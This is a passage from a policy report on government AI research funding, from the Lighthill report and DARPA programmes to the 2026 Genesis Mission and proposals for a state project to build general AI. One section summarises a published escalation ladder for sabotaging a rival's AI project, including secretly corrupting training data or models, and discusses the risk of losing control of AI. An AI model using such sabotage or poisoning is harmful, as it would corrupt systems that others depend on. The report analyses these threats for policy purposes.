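People still disagree about how much damage the report did. Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the usual account, in which AI research survived at only a few British universities until 1983, when the government began funding it again through the £350 million Alvey programme, a response to competition from Japan. Lighthill himself claimed in 1982 that the changes following his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He was hardly a neutral judge, and two reviewers had recommended that autumn a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Their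 advice suggests that good work had survived there but needed more support.

Lighthill was right that search alone would not produce general AI soon, but that was a weak reason to let the field shrink. Ten years later, Britain was paying to expand it again in a hurry.

### Congress, DARPA and military relevance

The American turn towards applications began in 1969, during the Vietnam War, when Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, attributes a swift decline in some of the military's basic research to the amendment. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it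 had adopted to comply. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, recalled that the office emphasised possible impact over theory in its AI submissions to Congress.

Accounts of the resulting cuts differ. According to Technology's Stories, the agency began to cut AI funding in the early 1970s, once it was clear that the field's pioneers could not keep their promises. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although officials demanded more reports and more tangible results. Robotics did lose funding, which hurt SRI, a California research institute that had committed heavily to it. Because several US agencies funded computing, the National Science Foundation could take over some of the basic research that the Pentagon gave up.

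DARPA changed the kind of research it paid for more than the amount. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wanted every proposal to state what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the intermediate tests would be. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the computing office's spending at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent by 1980. The questions were sensible, and even researchers who disliked them conceded they brought some improvements, but nobody can answer them well about an idea whose uses are still unknown.

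DARPA's speech programme shows that a definite target can be useful and that a funder can easily misjudge the result. From 1971 the agency spent $3 million a year for five years on machines to understand continuous speech. Roberts had wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers settled on 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but DARPA and the researchers had not agreed on all the test details in advance. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency ended it without the second five years Roberts had intended.

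Most of the teams gave their systems rules of English and information about what a speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, used statistics instead. Their program treated words as the hidden causes of the sounds it received. It used estimates of how often one word follows another, and of which sounds each word produces, to find the sequence of words most likely to have produced the recording. This method, the hidden Markov model, used no grammar, which put it well outside the mainstream of AI at the university, but it soon began to outperform its rivals.

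The Bakers founded Dragon Systems, which won DARPA contracts from 1986 and in 1997 released dictation software that recognised 23,000 words of continuous speech. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could have predicted which approach would win, and that funders should therefore support competing ones. The goal was specialised, but the winning method relied on learning from data rather than on built-in knowledge, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest. The software was released 26 years after the research programme began, so officials who wait until the need is obvious may start too late.

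### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry tried to plan a new kind of computer through its Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The ministry based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the machine works out that Anna is Clara's grandmother. The engineers planned computers with many processors that could follow different chains of inference at the same time. They hoped such machines could use large stores of human knowledge. One of the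 main motives was to translate between languages.

Several foreign computer scientists evaluated the project favourably when it ended. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited it with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and with enormous gains from parallel processing. But some of the evaluators had close ties to the project. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, said that he had been a visitor there and then held a grant to return. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was how Japan's experts had gathered information and agreed on a plan, although the project was meant to build computers. Watkins, drawing on a New York Times article from June 1992, lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as another benefit.

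The engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but very few customers wanted one. Ordinary computers became faster and cheaper every year, and companies already had software for them. Faster inference also did not supply the knowledge the machines were supposed to use. People had to write that knowledge down as rules, and much of what a translator knows is very hard to express that way. The project had tied its programming language, hardware and theory of intelligence together, so it could not easily replace any one of them that disappointed.

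### Strategic Computing

Alarm at the Japanese project helped DARPA persuade Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the initiative's history but later withdrew its support, so their account is better informed than most and not an official defence.

Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology. He pictured a pyramid with chips and research equipment at the bottom, new kinds of computer above them, AI software above those, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would pay only for things the armed forces could use. He insisted on three applications: a driverless land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The programme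 therefore pursued general and specialised AI together.

| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Driverless land vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon continued with its own research vehicle, NavLab |
| Pilot's assistant | Some components were useful, but DARPA cancelled the project |
| Naval battle management | The Navy got two working systems for planning and analysis |
| Expert system adaptable to any job | Its parts worked separately, but nobody could combine them |
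| Computer vision | Researchers found no method that made consistent sense of camera data |
| Speech and language | Researchers met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Computers with many processors | They worked, but a leading maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994 |
| Chip-making service for universities | It served many researchers and continued with DARPA's money |

An expert system applies rules that programmers have obtained from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general version that engineers could adapt to a vehicle, a cockpit or a fleet, and much of the rest of its plan depended on getting one. The new computers helped less than Kahn had hoped, because they suited problems that could be split into many parts and worked on at the same time, while most AI programs of the time reasoned one step at a time.

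Management made matters worse. DARPA tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work, and three of the programme's leaders, including Kahn and Cooper, left within months of one another in 1985. Budget cuts followed. But Roland and Shiman identify a deeper problem, which is that DARPA was trying to schedule the connection of parts that nobody had yet invented. The managers of the Apollo programme could plan how to join the parts of a spacecraft because engineers already had those parts or knew how to make them.

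Federal spending on basic AI research grew during DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, even though DARPA had justified the programme to Congress by its applications. It almost doubled between 1984 and 1988, from $44 million to $86 million, while spending on applied research tripled.

The most famous product, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was not one of Cooper's three applications. In the months before the 1991 Gulf War, it helped officers plan the movement of people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Hedberg (2002) reports that Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, claimed DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI within a few months. Roland and Shiman repeat a more modest version, that DART justified only Strategic Computing's spending on AI.

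Reis's claim deserves some caution because he ran the agency that paid for DART. DART was also not the only new planning software in that war. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes a separate system that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed with the Military Airlift Command, which was flying more than 100 missions a day. Still, DART was plainly useful, and its field owed a good deal to more general research. In the 1960s and 1970s, SRI's researchers did lasting work on planning while trying to build an intelligent robot called Shakey. Lighthill disliked projects of this sort, and DARPA turned away from them.

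### The driverless-vehicle contests

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004, this time with a prize instead of a master plan. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest, within a time limit, over about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle went just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize in 2005, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course and Stanford's won. In 2007 it moved the contest to streets on a disused air base, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon, which had kept NavLab going after Strategic Computing, won.

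Stanford's 2005 car shows what the contest encouraged. Its lasers could measure whether the ground was flat only at short range, while its camera could see much further but could not measure the surface. The software recorded how the flat ground near the car looked to the camera and searched for similar-looking ground further ahead. It repeated this continually as the desert changed, so the car could drive faster than with its lasers alone.

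DARPA had chosen a specialised problem that was ready for a contest. Anyone could see whether a vehicle had finished, and the agency did not prescribe how to build one. It also repeated the contest after an embarrassing first attempt. By then teams could draw on two decades of work on sensors, vision and computing, some of it from projects that had officially failed.

DARPA's driverless-vehicle contests did more for industry than for the armed forces. Google recruited leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the self-driving project it began in 2009. Congress had wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, but the Army fell far short. The work also cost more than the prize money, because universities and sponsors paid for much of it.

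### Neural networks before 2012

While governments were paying for logic machines and expert systems, a few researchers kept working on neural networks. Most of the field had lost interest in them by the late 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most persistent, had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the American military's role in funding AI. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, an independent body that gets much of its money from Canadian governments, started a programme under Hinton that brought together researchers who still believed in the approach, including LeCun and Bengio. The programme cost far less than Strategic Computing.

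In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs named the objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per picture. Theirs missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and the same methods later led to large language models.

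This was a cheap and unfashionable bet on a general method of learning, and it had a very large return. But the institute was not funding a plan to build general AI, and not all of the technical ideas lasted. In 2006 Hinton had attracted new interest with a way of training a network one layer at a time, but the winning network of 2012 did not use it. That network was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors made for video games. The grants mattered mainly because they supported people who understood neural networks and could teach students, so there were researchers ready to use the data and processors when they arrived.

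Companies also deserve some of the credit. LeCun did much of his early work at Bell Laboratories, owned by the telephone company AT&T, and companies designed the graphics processors for their own customers.

### How far the cases support a general rule

The Fifth Generation project and DARPA's general expert system were large directed programmes that failed, while the Bakers and Hinton succeeded with small, varied grants. This pattern may not hold for government AI funding in general.

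Size was probably not the main problem, however. In the 1960s DARPA gave generous support to a few universities without asking for particular products, and the National Research Council credits it with creating AI as a scientific discipline. Speech recognition later did well within Strategic Computing, a very large programme. From the 1980s DARPA held annual tests in which universities and companies from several countries worked on the same material. The best techniques spread quickly, although critics thought the tests also discouraged unusual ones. A large programme can evidently succeed when it has a clear measure of success and leaves the choice of method open. Committing the money to one design before anyone knows whether it works is riskier. That risk also supports JASON's later advice to keep the Pentagon's general AI portfolio modest.

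The comparison also suffers from hindsight. People remember a billion-dollar programme whether or not it succeeds, but they remember a small grant only if something came of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government makes 1,000 grants of $500,000 and two of them each lead to a breakthrough. Each breakthrough appears to have cost only $500,000, but the policy cost $500 million, or $250 million per breakthrough. That may still be a good price. Judging it would require counting the grants for ideas that led nowhere, and nobody has a full list of those.

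These cases are also less independent than they seem. The Japanese project prompted both Alvey and Strategic Computing, and all three relied heavily on the belief, common around 1980, that intelligence consists mainly of applying rules to knowledge. If that belief was wrong, it could have damaged all three projects however well they were managed.

These failures also do not show that a large project to build general AI would fail now. Strategic Computing aimed to build machines that could carry out ten billion instructions per second. At one operation per instruction, such a machine would need about 30 million years to perform the 10²⁵ operations that the House bill of 2026 sets as its threshold. General AI may not need that much computing, but no style of management could have produced today's models in 1993.

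The speech programme of the 1970s is better evidence than most of the other cases because it relies less on picking successes in hindsight. DARPA funded several approaches to the same problem at once, before anyone knew which would work, and the one that used no knowledge of grammar went on to lead the field. A funder that backed only the approach most experts preferred would not have supported it.

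## What public money can add when companies build general AI

For most of AI's history, governments paid for much of the research that companies thought too uncertain. Several of the world's richest companies are now trying to build general AI, so a government that wants to influence the result has to work out what its money would add.

### The economic test for public research

Economists usually advise governments to fund valuable research that nobody else would do. A company compares a project's cost with what it expects to earn, which may be a small part of the project's value to everyone. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would be worth $100 million to the public, but a company could earn only $20 million from it because rivals would copy the results. The company will refuse, and the public will miss a net gain of $70 million unless the government pays.

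Companies often spend too little on basic research, since a discovery about how neural networks learn helps every company that reads about it. Obama's officials made this argument in 2016, citing studies suggesting that total spending on research and development was only a quarter to a half of the level best for economic growth.

Officials can easily forget to check whether somebody else would do the work. Let *V* be a project's value to the public, *C* its cost, and *q* the chance that a company would do it anyway. Public funding then produces an average net gain of

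(1 − *q*) × *V* − *C*.

Public money can add more by funding a less valuable project if companies are unlikely to do it themselves. In a hypothetical example, two projects each cost $100 million. The first is worth $1 billion, but companies are 95 per cent likely to do it anyway, so public money adds only $50 million on average, which is less than the project costs. The second is worth $300 million, and companies are only 10 per cent likely to do it, so public money adds $270 million on average.

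In 2016 general AI seemed to pass this test because it offered no near-term profit. It is now much harder to argue that nobody else will try to build it, so the economic case for paying to build it has weakened as general AI has come to seem closer. But companies may still neglect some kinds of research on it, and a public version may be worth funding even when a company is certain to do the work, if the company would keep its results secret.

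### Public and private spending

The latest official figures for federal spending come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The table compares these figures with the 2015 figure and the capital spending four companies planned for 2026.

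| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, unclassified | 2015 | $1.1 billion |
| Federal AI research, final budgets | 2024 | $3.9 billion |
| Federal AI research, estimate | 2025 | $4.2 billion |
| Federal AI research, president's request | 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned | 2026 | $725 billion |

Reported federal spending on AI almost quadrupled in ten years, and the request for 2026 would cut it by a third. The totals for 2024 to 2026 combine mainly AI programmes with the AI-related part of other computing programmes, and officials may have drawn the categories differently in 2015. According to the National Science and Technology Council, agencies tend to spend more than the president requests in areas they consider important, so the final amount for 2026 may be higher.

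Tom's Hardware reported the figure for the four companies after their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The figure is about 260 times the federal request, but that doesn't mean the companies do 260 times as much research as the government funds. Their capital spending buys land, buildings, chips and electrical equipment, and much of that equipment will serve customers rather than researchers. Federal research money pays largely for people and experiments.

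An older comparison uses more closely matched figures. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a federally funded defence laboratory, cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that large companies were spending about $30 billion a year on AI research and development. That was roughly 25 times the federal figure for 2016, so companies were already spending far more than the government when Obama and JASON gave their views. The laboratory concluded that the Pentagon should be "very strategic" about its own spending and use commercial technology where it could.

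Some advisers want the government to spend far more. SCSP (2024), a think tank chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that federal AI research received roughly $3 billion a year. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt also chaired, had set a target of $32 billion. But even $32 billion would be less than 5 per cent of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026, so the government would still have to look for work that companies leave undone.

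### Specialised work with public value

Governments could leave general AI to the companies and spend public money on particular problems, such as disease. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, argued for something similar in Townhall in autumn 2026. He wants companies to stop racing to build AI that designs its own successors and to "start curing disease". He proposes directing the federal Genesis Mission to cure cancer before the president's term ends in January 2029, on the president's orders. He also wants each leading developer to promise to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public.

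Thayer wants to apply the most general AI systems available to a specialised problem, and he expects companies to supply them. He does not ask anyone to build narrow AI, so his plan is more about how people use AI than which kind they develop.

His 75 per cent rule would also restrain companies less than it appears to. He cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run models for a practical purpose. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, with 40 serving users and 60 doing internal research. It could meet the rule by cutting research to 25 units and moving the rest to users. But it could also keep research at 60 units and expand its service to 180, which would take 2.4 times its current computing power. A company building data centres quickly might do this within a few years without slowing its research. A limit on the amount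 of computing power used for self-improvement would come closer to what Thayer wants.

The cancer target is even less realistic. Thayer thinks the bottleneck in medical discovery may now be computing power rather than ideas, and he points to hundreds of open mathematical problems that he says unreleased models have resolved. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, but doctors have to test a treatment on patients, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Cancer is also many diseases, which need different treatments. Better models could shorten the search for promising drugs, but they could not produce a tested cure for cancer in little more than two years.

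Cancer is also a mixed case under the economic test. A successful new cancer drug can earn its maker billions of dollars, so companies already have a strong reason to look for one. They have much less reason to test whether a cheap, off-patent drug helps against cancer, because any manufacturer could sell it. They also have less reason to develop new antibiotics, which sell in small quantities because doctors try to keep them in reserve. A health ministry could use AI for this work without competing with the drug companies.

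Public money may be even better spent on data. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the public archive of protein structures that AlphaFold was trained on, because all its rivals could use it too. Careful records of failed treatments would have similar value, because companies seldom gain by publishing their failures.

Leaving general AI to companies makes sense only if they neglect specialised work and if general-purpose models will not soon make the government's systems obsolete. The government can reduce the risk of obsolescence by paying for data and trials, which remain useful when the model changes. More seriously, the policy does not address the dangers of the general AI that companies keep building, so an official who fears those dangers would need another policy as well.

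### Safety, evaluation and verification

Companies have good reason to make their products dependable, because customers avoid products that fail. They have less reason to prevent harm to everyone else. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It saves the public $100 million on average, so it is well worth the cost. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the precaution saves the company just $10 million on average, so the company probably won't take it.

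MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave a related reason why companies may not provide what governments need. Its study sorted uses of AI by the amount of labelled data available and the seriousness of an error. Advertising has plenty of data, and a badly chosen advertisement hurts nobody. In military and intelligence work, people can die if a system confidently recommends the wrong action. The laboratory therefore advised heavy government investment in "robust AI", which includes making systems secure and able to explain their results. Strangely, it put driverless cars among the uses with minor consequences, although it also discussed a driverless Uber that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Commercial products can evidently need great reliability too, so there will be commercial demand for some research on robustness.

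Independent evaluation is another good use of public money, because a company that tests its own model profits when the results look good. Townhall reports that developers agreed in September's White House accord to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Evaluators paid by the company would have some reason to be lenient. Public funding could remove that pressure, though the company would still control the evaluators' access unless the law guaranteed it.

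In arms control, verification means checking that another party is keeping to an agreed limit. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development would fail partly because no state could check what the others were doing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers, at the time. They suggest that an AI system could inspect the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the centre was creating a banned kind of model, so the owner would not have to show its secrets to a human inspector. They call the idea speculative, and the inspecting system would itself have to be trustworthy. But this research easily passes the economic test, because a company has little prospect of selling such a system until states have agreed on limits to verify.

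More research can solve only part of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues separate "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear measure of success, from "wicked" ones, which change as people try to solve them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a tame problem, while persuading many countries to keep the same model away from terrorists is a wicked one. A research agency can fund work on tame problems, but wicked ones also need diplomats, inspectors and laws.

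The case for funding safety research depends on companies spending too little on it, which is plausible but difficult to measure. Safety research and product development often overlap, as they did when OpenAI used human preferences to train ChatGPT. If a government paid for tests that a company would have run anyway, it would only save the company money. A law that made companies pay for all the harm they caused would also correct much of the underspending without a research grant. Such a law would not help with a disaster so large that the company could never pay for the damage, so public safety research is best justified when it addresses disasters of that size.

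### Public computing and open research

Universities may also need public money just to take part in general AI research. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House bill to pause AI development, would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Few university departments could pay that for one experiment, and the largest models need much more computing power.

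*The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the White House asked in April for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. That would pay for many university experiments, but it is only about one six-hundredth of the four companies' planned capital spending. The same budget proposal would cut research outside defence by 10 per cent. A government that buys computers while cutting grants may have too few people to use them well.

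A shortage of skilled people is already a constraint. The National Science and Technology Council notes that many researchers lack the technical expertise to use the most powerful computers. It says agencies are developing remedies, including simpler software, cloud access and better training. In 2016, Obama's officials warned that universities would struggle to keep teachers because industry salaries were rising faster. SCSP wants federal money to support talent, data and algorithms as well as hardware, which is a better plan than buying chips alone.

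Publicly funded computers also fall behind quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. If that continued, a public programme that could pay for a tenth of the largest training run when it began could pay for only an eightieth three years later, unless its budget grew too. A government that tried to keep universities level with the leading companies would therefore have to increase its spending as fast as they did.

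Universities can do useful work without matching companies' resources. In 2012, Hinton's students used two graphics processors to train the network that won the ImageNet contest, though a similar opportunity may not exist now. Researchers can study how an open-weight model works without paying to train one. They can also test unfamiliar designs at a small scale, which is especially valuable if LeCun or Marcus is right that present methods lack something essential. A company committed to language models has less reason to pay for research that might make its investment worthless.

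Public computing is therefore worth buying if important ideas can still come from people without the largest machines. If progress now depended almost entirely on scale, most of this money would train good graduates for the companies and produce few advances. That would still have some value, because governments need people who can understand what companies are doing. Publishing the results openly is also a problem for anyone who sees AI as a contest between states, because rivals can read them too.

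### A state project to build general AI

The most ambitious use of public money would be to pay for general AI itself. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this the first of its ten key recommendations in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI, a reference to the secret wartime project that produced the atomic bomb.

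The commission says general AI would be "as good as or better than" people in every area of thought, but also that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description requires superintelligence, while a machine that only equalled people would meet the first. Congress could therefore fund the project without having decided which kind of machine to pursue.

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the necessary equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before others. The recommendation does not require a state laboratory, and it does not specify a sum of money or any safety measures.

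Several companies are already doing what the project would pay them to do. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American national output. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year, and four companies alone plan to invest almost six times that in 2026. Under the economic test, a subsidy would be justified only if it made general AI arrive sooner and the earlier date were worth the money. The commission evidently thought the earlier date was worth it, because it feared that China might build general AI first.

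In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) also considered American leadership in general AI vital, but they thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a precedent. They preferred the Apollo programme because it had involved the whole of society. Their approach would leave more room for spreading AI through the economy, which Jeffrey Ding considers more important than being first.

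Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different reason for a state project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no start-up could safely handle superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. He expected the American government to become closely involved by 2027 or 2028, with the companies working for it much as defence contractors do. Like the commission, he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but he put more weight on security and public authority.

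An international project would avoid giving general AI to one state. The idea is often called a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, which illustrates the main obstacle to a shared AI project. Rivals would have to trust a joint institution with a technology that each might prefer to control. They would also have to stop their own companies from building general AI outside the project.

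### Provocation and sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national project to build superintelligence because they accept that it could give one state overwhelming power. They imagine the project as a large desert compound that satellites could easily see. If the Americans kept control of the superintelligence, they could dominate China, and if they lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect would give China a motive to attack before the project succeeded.

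An attack need not begin with missiles. The paper describes a series of steps that a rival could take:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that training produces a disappointing result.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre or the power plants that serve it.
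5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Secret sabotage could be hard to recognise, because training runs sometimes fail on their own. Putting the data centre underground would protect it from some missiles but not from spies or hackers. It would also take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

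Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stalemate "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state would hold back from seeking a monopoly because it expected the others to disable its project. Nuclear deterrence worked in a similar way, but states could usually tell whether somebody had launched a missile. It may be much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

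Their argument also proves less about public ownership than it first seems to. They imagined the desert compound themselves; the commission proposed contracts with companies. Private data centres are just as visible from space and as easy to attack. If China feared an American company's superintelligence as much as an American government's, leaving the work to companies would not remove its motive to attack. A state project makes matters worse mainly because it signals that the government wants to win a race, as the commission's word "racing" makes very clear.

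A race could also make officials accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that a government afraid of losing to a rival might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of its AI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the proposed contest a "suicide race". A state project would need at least a limit like Compton's, though nobody can yet calculate the risk from general AI the way physicists calculated the risk from the bomb.

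The government may be able to protect a lead in less provocative ways. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposes combining the federal offices that enforce export controls and sanctions, because China has persistently evaded both. Restricting a rival's supply of chips also creates tension, but it does not require the government to build a machine it may be unable to control.

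### Hiring, speed and private control

A state laboratory would struggle to recruit leading AI researchers. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, while these researchers can earn many times that at a company. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the best researchers are Chinese nationals. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a secret project would exclude many of these researchers.

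A government laboratory might also be too slow. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb about three years after the Army took charge of it in 1942, so a government can move fast when its leaders agree and a war gives them unusual powers. Strategic Computing, which had peacetime budgets and frequent changes of management, is a less encouraging precedent. A new laboratory would start behind companies that already have trained staff, working models and chips.

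The commission's contracts would avoid most of these problems, because companies would continue to employ the researchers and run the machines. But the contracts would also leave much of the technology in private hands. State projects that rely more on companies for speed do less to change who controls the result.

Some people support public involvement to gain control over AI rather than to speed it up. They think it is dangerous in itself for a few executives to decide how an extremely powerful machine behaves. Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development* quotes Obama making a mild version of this argument in 2016, that public funding would help to get the values in AI "properly debated". The economic test leaves out this concern if *V* counts only useful results. An official could include democratic control in *V*, but would then have to say how much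 it was worth.

The worry has some public support. Thayer cites a September 2026 poll in which a majority of respondents wanted superintelligence development halted immediately, and another in which 63 per cent believed the technology could destroy humanity. But respondents who wanted a halt were not asking the government to build superintelligence instead.

State control has dangers of its own, since a government already commands an army and a police force. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime". An elected government may be easier to hold to account than a company's board, but only if courts, legislators and journalists can find out what it is doing, which would be harder with a secret project. A government can also control a technology without owning it, as it does by inspecting privately owned nuclear power stations.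 Concern about private control therefore justifies a state project only if inspection and binding law would not be enough, and the United States has not yet seriously tried either on general AI.

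## How governments divide their AI research money now

Few governments say whether they favour specialised or general AI, but their budgets give some idea. A minister who makes general AI a priority may mean building it, applying the AI that already exists, making general AI safe, or watching for its arrival. Most of the best-known programmes apply AI. Governments also spend heavily on computing power that could serve any of these purposes, but very little on safety and testing.

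### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission. Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire general AI. The Genesis Mission is instead meant to "accelerate the application of AI" to scientific problems.

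The Department of Energy runs the mission and has to connect its supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories into a platform. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no money and made much of the work "subject to available appropriations", so agencies had to pay for it from budgets that Congress controls.

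Trump's order covers both specialised and general-purpose AI. It calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models for a single scientific field, and for AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine steps. Such agents usually run on general-purpose models. A laboratory looking for a stronger alloy could use a general-purpose model to propose a mixture, a specialised model to predict its strength, and a robot to make and test a sample. The test result would then improve the next prediction.

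In July 2026 the Trump administration announced that more than 15 agencies would commit over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, none of which is to build general AI. They include studying hundreds of rare childhood cancers, planning the electricity grid, speeding up the design of nuclear weapon components, and tracing nuclear debris to its source. The Department of Veterans Affairs will train specialised AI models on health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier. NASA plans to use agents to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

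Some of this work easily passes the economic test for public research. One challenge is to find new uses for existing drugs, and others rely on federal records that no company could assemble. The case for public research into better computer chips is weaker, because chip-makers already have a strong reason to do it themselves.

### How much money there is

According to the White House, the $5 billion covers research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and the use of research facilities, so not all of it is money for new research projects. The announcement does not give a breakdown or the number of years over which agencies will provide the total. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. If both sums count towards the $5 billion, the Pentagon is contributing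 about 30 per cent.

The Department of Energy also announced its first 278 projects in July. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, put the money available for them at about $293 million, far less than the $5 billion. That averages about $1 million per project. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) describes the largest award, Prometheus, a three-year, $60 million project that aims to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors.

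The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by non-profit organisations. More than 5,000 teams applied, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, so fewer than 6 per cent were selected. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

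The mission also has other funding. GovCon Wire reports that the department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, and that a $1 billion partnership with Japan began in June. In October the department added $159 million for 12 larger projects, including work on fusion energy and chip design.

Eleven companies pledged a further $2.4 billion on 8 October. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chip-maker AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the pledges are credits and tools, not cash. The White House did not say how it calculated their value or when researchers would receive them.

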